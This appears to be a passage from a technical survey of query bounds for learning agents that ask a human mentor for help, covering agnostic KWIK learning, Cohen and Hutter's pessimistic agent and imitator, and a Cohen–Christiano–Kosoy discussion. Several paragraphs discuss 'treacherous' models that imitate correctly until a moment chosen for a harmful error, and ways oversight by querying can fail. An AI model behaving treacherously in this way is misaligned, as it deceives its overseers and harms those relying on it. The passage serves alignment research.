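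The pessimistic agent keeps some protection in this situation. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on a rival model that copies the true world-model but predicts no reward once some event E has happened. Their class also contains such rivals for false models, provided a program can check for E within the limits they set. If a false model predicts well enough to keep a large weight, its rival may also stay in the top set and deter the agent from causing E. But there is no longer a guarantee that at least one model will keep its weight. If a series of false models displaced one another, each rival might drop out along with the model it copied.

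### Agnostic KWIK

*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extends the KWIK definition to hypothesis classes that may not contain the true function. As Gangrade and colleagues summarise it, the learner is given a number Δ such that some hypothesis in its class stays within Δ of the true function. It must still limit its abstentions, but its answers may be off by slightly more than 2Δ. If Δ is zero, the class contains the true function and the 2Δ allowance disappears.

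A modified form of enumeration shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose that the class is finite, the labels have no noise and the bound Δ applies at every input. The learner keeps each hypothesis that has been within Δ of every label so far, so it never discards the good one. For a new input, it looks at the highest and lowest predictions among the survivors:

- If they differ by at most 2Δ, the learner answers with the midpoint. The good hypothesis is within Δ of the midpoint and the truth is within Δ of the good hypothesis, so the answer is off by at most 2Δ.
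- If they differ by more than 2Δ, the learner abstains. No label can be within Δ of both, so the learner discards at least one hypothesis.

It therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as ordinary enumeration does.

In general, no learner can promise better accuracy than this with a limited number of abstentions. For example, if Δ = 1 and the two hypotheses always predict 10 and 12, the truth at a new input may be anywhere from 9 to 13. The best possible answer is then 11, which may be off by 2, so a learner that had to be more accurate would have to abstain. A label of 11 would fit both hypotheses, so an adversary could give that label at one new input after another and force abstentions without limit.

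For larger classes, the learner can have to abstain much more often. Szita and Szepesvári find that agnostic learning can be substantially slower even for simple problems. For linear functions, an adversary can force exponentially many abstentions by showing the learner nearly orthogonal unit vectors and reporting 0 for each.

Without approximation error, outputs of 0 on d independent vectors would prove that every weight is zero. With approximation error, the learner must also consider a weight vector of length 3Δ that points in the next direction the adversary will show. This function predicts 3Δ in that direction and, if the angles between directions are wide enough, at most Δ in every earlier one, so the earlier zeros don't rule it out. The true output at the next vector could therefore be as low as −Δ, if the zero function is the good hypothesis, or as high as 4Δ, if the other function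 is. No answer is within 2Δ of both, so the learner has to abstain. The number of directions that fit at such angles grows exponentially with d, as it did for ReLU units.

Szita and Szepesvári prove that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still yields an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, so an agent can explore with a model that is only approximately right. But the agent can't remove the remaining error by exploring more, and the error adds up over the steps of a plan. If each predicted reward is off by 2Δ, the estimated value of a policy can be off by 2Δ/(1−γ), which is 20Δ when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

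The learner also has to know Δ. An active learning algorithm in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) doesn't need to know the corresponding quantity, κ. It works with a set of functions that estimate the probability of a positive label, the best of which may be off by up to κ at any input. However, its error guarantee still assumes that κ is no larger than the target accuracy ε.

Agnostic KWIK limits abstentions and accepts less accurate answers. Gangrade and colleagues make the opposite choice and let the learner abstain for as long as its class can't represent the truth. The functions in their class may output ⊥. For the lamp that needs both switches, one such function could copy switch 2 when switches 1 and 2 match and output ⊥ when they differ. This function is never wrong, whereas any function that just copies a single switch is sometimes wrong. The learner is measured against the function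 in the class that abstains least without making mistakes. Such a function always exists because the class includes one that abstains on every input.

When the surviving functions disagree, the algorithm abstains at random a small fraction of the time to get labels, and otherwise gives an answer that at least one of them supports. A function that often errs is soon ruled out, but the learner may repeat its errors until then. With 100 functions and a million rounds, the mistakes and abstentions beyond the best function's are each on the order of 10,000, ignoring logarithms. This falls far short of the KWIK standard, which allows no inaccurate answers.

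### A class meant to contain everything

Universal-AI researchers guard against a class that leaves out the truth by making the class enormous. Cohen and Hutter's main example is the set of all semicomputable world-models, whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. If the world follows any rule of this kind, the class contains that rule. For the imitator, Cohen and colleagues suggest the set of all programs that compute a policy, and remark that requiring a countable class "is not restrictive in theory".

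The first drawback is the amount of computation. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the pessimistic agent by checking models in order of prior weight and stopping when the remaining ones have too little weight to matter. In principle, this makes an infinite class manageable, but the algorithm may have to check an enormous number of models before it stops. For example, after 100 tosses of a fair coin, the true model has assigned the observed sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A complicated model with those tosses written into it has assigned the sequence a probability of 1, so it could outweigh the true model even if its prior weight was almost 10³⁰ times smaller. The algorithm has to check every model that might outweigh the true one in this way, and there may be more than 10³⁰ of them.

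The algorithm must then plan by looking ahead and considering every possible history, which takes 29 steps for a value estimate within 0.05 at γ = 0.9. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8²⁹ (about 10²⁶) histories of that length.

Designers can make the class smaller. Cohen and colleagues point out that their imitator is computable if its models are programs that run in linear time, meaning in time proportional to the length of the input. But then the mentor's policy has to be such a program too, so designers again face the question of whether the class contains the mentor's policy, which the large class was supposed to settle.

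The second drawback is that a class with so many members must give most of them tiny prior weights, and both agents' guarantees weaken as the weight of the true hypothesis falls. If each extra bit of program halves the weight and the shortest program for a mentor's policy is a million bits long, the policy's weight is about 2^−1,000,000, and α has to be smaller still. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a policy may be short in one language and long in another. An imitator might therefore neglect a policy that it would have considered had a different language been chosen. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear standard for choosing one.

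Letting the mentor choose the first N actions can raise the true policy's weight, by an amount that depends on how many alternatives each action rules out. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely policies. If each action rules out half of those that remain, the true policy has all the weight after ten steps. If the policies resemble h₀ and the hₙ, so that each action rules out only one, the true policy's weight rises only from 1/1,024 to 1/512 after 512 steps. Cohen and colleagues describe this pattern as the extreme case in which training barely helps.

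They doubt that any class, however large, will contain a real mentor. Their results require a class that includes the truth, which they name as one of the main weaknesses. They write that "in many contexts, the realizability assumption is infeasible", because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. Their theorems don't cover a class that contains only a close approximation, but they think it plausible that if the best approximation seldom causes some bad event, the imitator will seldom cause it either.

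That may offer little protection if the best approximation is poor. In their restaurant experiment, each model includes a given specification with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the mentor actually asks for a Michelin star 95% of the time, and we consider this specification by itself with the three probabilities equally likely at first, the imitator rules out probability 1 as soon as a query returns a recommendation without a star. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, there is a 98% chance that this happens before the imitator becomes sure of probability 1 and stops querying. The imitator then almost certainly settles on 2/3, the nearest remaining probability. It stops querying about the star and omits it a third of the time, compared with 5% for the mentor.

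## What each query bound guarantees

A KWIK bound caps the total number of queries before the run starts, so designers can plan for how much of a person's time the agent might need. The theorems about agents with mentors also imply that queries become rare, but under the weakest of them, an agent could still query its mentor tens of thousands of times in a million steps and never stop querying.

| Learner or agent | What the theorem limits | What can still happen |
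|---|---|---|
| KWIK learner | The number of abstentions over the whole run, with probability at least 1−δ | The last abstention may come at any time |
| Kosoy's delegating agent | The number of delegations, with high probability | The limit grows with the planning horizon |
| Plaut and colleagues' agents | The expected number of queries in T steps, which grows more slowly than T | The number has no limit as T grows |
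| Imitator | The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities | Infinitely many queries |
| Pessimistic agent | The query probability, which tends to 0 | Infinitely many queries, with no known rate of decline |

Kosoy's result is the closest to a KWIK bound. It limits the number of times the agent delegates over an endless run. Apart from an unspecified constant, the limit depends only on things the designers choose or assume, such as the number of hypotheses and the discount factor γ. But the limit rises as γ approaches 1, and the theorem allows a small probability that no limit holds.

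Plaut and colleagues' agents need the total number of steps, T, in advance, and an agent set up for a million steps has no guarantee beyond the millionth. The share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor also falls slowly. In their work on avoiding catastrophe, it falls to 1% after a trillion steps if one number describes each input, and after 10⁸⁴ steps if ten numbers do, ignoring constants and logarithms.

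### A probability that tends to zero

For the pessimistic agent, Cohen and Hutter prove only that the query probability tends to 0. If the probability at step t is 1/t, the expected number of queries in a million steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000,000, or about 14. If the probability is instead 1/ln t (and 1 at the first two steps), the expected number is about 79,000. Another million steps would add less than one expected query in the first case and about 70,000 in the second.

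Both sums grow without limit as the run continues, so by a standard result in probability theory, an agent with either query probability is certain to query infinitely often.

The theorem also allows an agent to query at each of the first billion steps, because a limit doesn't depend on any finite number of early steps. The query probability must eventually fall below 1% and stay there, but the time this takes can differ from run to run, and nobody has bounded even its average.

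Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they say they know of no finite performance bound for agents in general environments, except on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy. Regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps, as Kosoy's two mirror worlds show.

This explains why the agent has no regret bound, but it doesn't fully explain why its queries have no bound. Traps alone don't prevent a finite result about queries, since the imitator has one in equally general environments. The agent's query probability falls because the mentor's apparent advantage disappears, and the proof doesn't show how long that takes. Cohen and colleagues describe the imitator's error bounds as the first finite ones for an agent acting in such environments, and they note that imitation is easier than reinforcement learning.

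### Three ways to read the cubed sum

Let θ be the imitator's query probability at a given step. The theorem limits the expected sum of θ³ over all steps to

S = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions, w is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy, and α sets how improbable a model can be and still count.

A finite sum of cubes is a stronger guarantee than a limit of 0. The theorem rules out a query probability θ of 1/ln t, which tends to 0 but whose cubes have an infinite sum. It permits 1/t, whose cubes add up to about 1.2, and t^(−0.4), whose cubes add up to about 5.6. An agent with a query probability of t^(−0.4) would still make about 6,600 queries in a million steps and infinitely many in all.

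To turn S into a number of queries, Cohen and colleagues use the fact that the average of a set of non-negative numbers is never more than the cube root of the average of their cubes. Over T steps, the cubes average at most S/T in expectation, so θ averages at most (S/T)^(1/3). Multiplying by T gives the limit on the expected number of queries:

T · (S/T)^(1/3) = T^(2/3) S^(1/3).

This bound grows more slowly than T, with a smaller exponent than the bounds of Plaut and colleagues. But it exceeds T in runs shorter than S steps, so it is only useful in longer ones. A run must last 1,000S steps before the bound limits queries to 10% of steps, and 1,000,000S steps before it limits them to 1%.

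S also limits how often the imitator is very uncertain. Each step with θ above some tolerance ε adds more than ε³ to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most S/ε³. Like a KWIK bound, this limit applies to the whole run and is polynomial in 1/ε. However, it counts steps with a high query probability, not queries, and the remaining steps may still produce infinitely many queries.

The imitator would be closer to a KWIK learner if it always queried when θ was above ε and never otherwise. As long as the true policy stayed in the top set, the probabilities the imitator used when acting alone would differ from the mentor's by at most ε in total. Each query would add more than ε² to the quantity that the proof limits, so the expected total number of queries would be at most S/ε². But the imitator would learn nothing from the steps where it didn't query, so small errors could continue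 forever. The original imitator keeps querying with small probabilities, which lets its errors shrink to zero but removes any limit on the total number of queries.

If every model of the mentor is deterministic, the imitator queries exactly when its top models disagree, so θ is always 0 or 1. Then θ³ equals θ, so S bounds the expected number of queries over the whole run.

The earlier example with hypotheses h₀, h₁, h₂, … is deterministic. With two actions, α = 0.001 and a prior weight w = 1/2 on the true policy h₀, S is 120 billion, but the imitator makes only nine queries. Counting the eliminated models gives a much tighter limit. Each query eliminates at least one model from the top set, and every model in that set has a prior weight of at least αw. The false models have a combined prior weight of 1−w, so the imitator can make at most (1−w)/(αw) queries, which is 1,000 here.

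### The bound and the restaurant experiment

The restaurant experiment has 17 possible actions, counting doing nothing, and 3¹² models with equal prior weights, so w is 1/531,441. With α = 10⁻¹⁴,

S = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

For the experiment's 32,768 steps, T^(2/3) S^(1/3) is about 6 × 10¹⁹ queries. The imitator made about 487. The bound holds but gives no information about this run, because it would also have allowed a query at every step. It would fall below one query per step only after 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps, or about 7 × 10³³ years at a billion steps a second.

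Since θ³ is never larger than θ, the cubed probabilities in the experiment added up to at most about 487 on average. S is therefore more than 10⁴⁷ times too large for the steps the experiment covered.

Part of the excess comes from the very small α. Making α 100,000 times larger would lower S to about 2 × 10³⁵ and still leave α more than three orders of magnitude below w. The proof also inflates S by allowing for up to 1/α, or 10¹⁴, models in the top set, although the class contains only 531,441. Using the actual class size with the original α lowers S to about 10⁴², which is still useless. Another factor of α⁻² arises because the proof bounds the error of a weighted average of the top models. A model with only a fraction α of the combined weight can have an error about 1/α times that of the average, and the proof squares these errors.

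The remaining large factor is 1/w. Cohen and colleagues note that when a predictor averages over all its models, its total error typically grows with the logarithm of 1/w, which is about 13 here. If it relies on its single most probable model instead, its error can grow with 1/w itself. The imitator uses several top models, but its bound also grows with 1/w.

### The weight of the truth

Designers can calculate a KWIK bound before the run because they know the hypothesis class and tolerances it depends on. They can also calculate S in advance for the restaurant experiment, because all the models have equal weight. If the weights were unequal, they would need to know which policy was true to find the weight they had given it.

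An error in estimating w can greatly increase S or remove the guarantee that the true policy stays in the top set. If designers set α to a thousandth of w, S grows roughly as 1/w⁴. Under a prior that halves a policy's weight for each extra bit of program, a policy that is ten bits longer then has an S about a trillion times as large. If designers have already fixed α at a thousandth of their assumed w and the true weight is 1,024 times smaller, S grows only by about that factor, but α is now larger than the true weight, so the true policy is no longer guaranteed to stay in the top set.

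Cohen and colleagues reply that pre-training, in which the mentor chooses the first N actions, can raise the weight of the truth, w. But it can't make S small, because w can't exceed 1. Even with w close to 1, guaranteeing a 99% probability that the true policy stays in the top set requires an α of about 0.01. With 17 actions, S is then about 612 million, and the N pre-training queries are in addition to any that S allows.

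Pre-training also can't eliminate a false model that matches the mentor until pre-training is over. Cohen presented the imitator to other alignment researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), and Christiano responded with a case in which such models force about 1/w queries. The case has N equally likely hypotheses about a deterministic mentor, and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one false hypothesis differs from all the rest. The agent therefore always sees one hypothesis that differs from the rest and can't tell whether it is the true one, so it has to query the mentor on all N decisions.

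A bound proportional to 1/w is therefore about the best anyone can prove without further assumptions, though S is far larger than that. Cohen accepted the conclusion but found the case implausible because most false models would mispredict the mentor early and often. Each reply would then eliminate a large share of them, so the number of queries would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. The remaining models would be "treacherous" ones, which predict correctly until a moment chosen for a harmful error.

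The number of queries would then depend on how much weight the treacherous models have compared with the true one. Christiano thought that in a model a trillion bits long, the intended version could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. The treacherous model would have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as much weight, and a number of queries proportional to that ratio would be unworkable. Cohen's best guess was that the treacherous model would be longer, because it has to work out the right answer before deciding whether to give it. Christiano objected that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. If Christiano is right, the true policy would have a tiny weight after any amount of pre-training on ordinary behaviour.

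In the same discussion, Kosoy sketched a rule that makes this ratio explicit, for two actions and deterministic hypotheses. The rule assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least w and all malign hypotheses together have at most m. The agent first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below w. It then takes an action if the hypotheses in favour outweigh those against by more than m, or if no surviving hypothesis is against. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

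While the surviving weight is much larger than m, each query removes about half of it. After that, each query removes at least one hypothesis of weight w or more. The total is roughly log₂(1/m) + m/w queries, or about 1,010 if m is one in a thousand and w is one in a million. The agent may still mispredict the mentor, but only in ways that the malign hypotheses could not have caused. The rule assumes that such mistakes are harmless, and someone must estimate both m and w, which Kosoy acknowledges is not easy.

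Christiano expected a version for mentors who act at random to need on the order of (m/w)² queries, or a million in this example. Cohen was more cautious about extending the result. Queries must eventually stop if their probability tends to 0 and can only be 0 or 1, but a probability that can take any value, such as 1/t, can tend to 0 while the expected number of queries grows without limit.

### What the number of queries leaves out

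None of these bounds restricts how the queries are spread over the run. A hundred queries in a row count the same as a hundred scattered over a year, though the scattered ones may interrupt the mentor far more. Cohen and colleagues describe a practical system by Hoque and others that starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the estimate falls below a lower one. It makes more queries in total but interrupts the human mentor less often.

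Queries may also come when nobody can answer them. Christiano listed as an open problem whether waiting for help is safe, or whether many systems might all stop at once. If a thousand copies of an agent have the same models and meet the same unfamiliar event, they will all ask at once, even if each has made very few queries before. Cohen commented in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the long-run percentage of steps with a query mattered, rather than the total. By that measure, even a query rate of 1/ln t is eventually satisfactory, but a low average doesn't prevent a thousand simultaneous requests.

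The bounds also don't depend on whether the mentor answers well. S is the same for a careless policy as for a careful one with the same prior weight, and the imitator may stop querying just as soon. More queries can also be more dangerous if the mentor sometimes errs. If each query carries a 0.01% chance of a fatal mistake by the mentor, an agent that makes 14 queries has a 99.9% chance of surviving them, while one that makes 79,000 has about a 0.04% chance.

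Cohen and Hutter point out another weakness of schemes in which a mentor watches the agent and intervenes when necessary. The mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for the mentor to stumble on alone. Their agent asks the mentor to choose an action, so the mentor doesn't have to judge the agent's plan, but this helps only on the steps where the agent asks.

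A bound that gives a rate can be informative even when the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues observe that if the mentor's policy will eventually cause a catastrophe, their regret bound still limits how quickly the agent becomes unsafe. A result that holds only in the limit can't bound that speed.

An agent may ask rarely because it has learned what to do or because it ignores what it doesn't know. The imitator's definition allows α = 1, which leaves only the most probable model in the top set. There can then be no disagreement between models, so the imitator never queries. In the restaurant experiment, it would pick one of 531,441 equally likely models and copy it forever. This would satisfy the theorem on queries, but the model would almost certainly be wrong. Badly chosen settings aren't the only cause of this kind of failure. Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result shows that without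 a learnable class of mentor policies, any agent whose queries grow more slowly than T can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

For this reason, Plaut and colleagues treat regret and the number of queries as separate objectives and require an agent to do well on both. The KWIK definition already combines the two requirements. Cohen and colleagues likewise say that their theorems on querying and accuracy would be uninteresting on their own, because an imitator that always asked would match the mentor exactly.

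It remains unclear how many queries a given level of safety requires. Christiano asked how many the imitator would need to keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1+ε of the mentor's, and expected the number to be at least proportional to 1/ε. Cohen thought the approach could meet such a bound but had not proved it, and had no result on how the number of queries would depend on ε.
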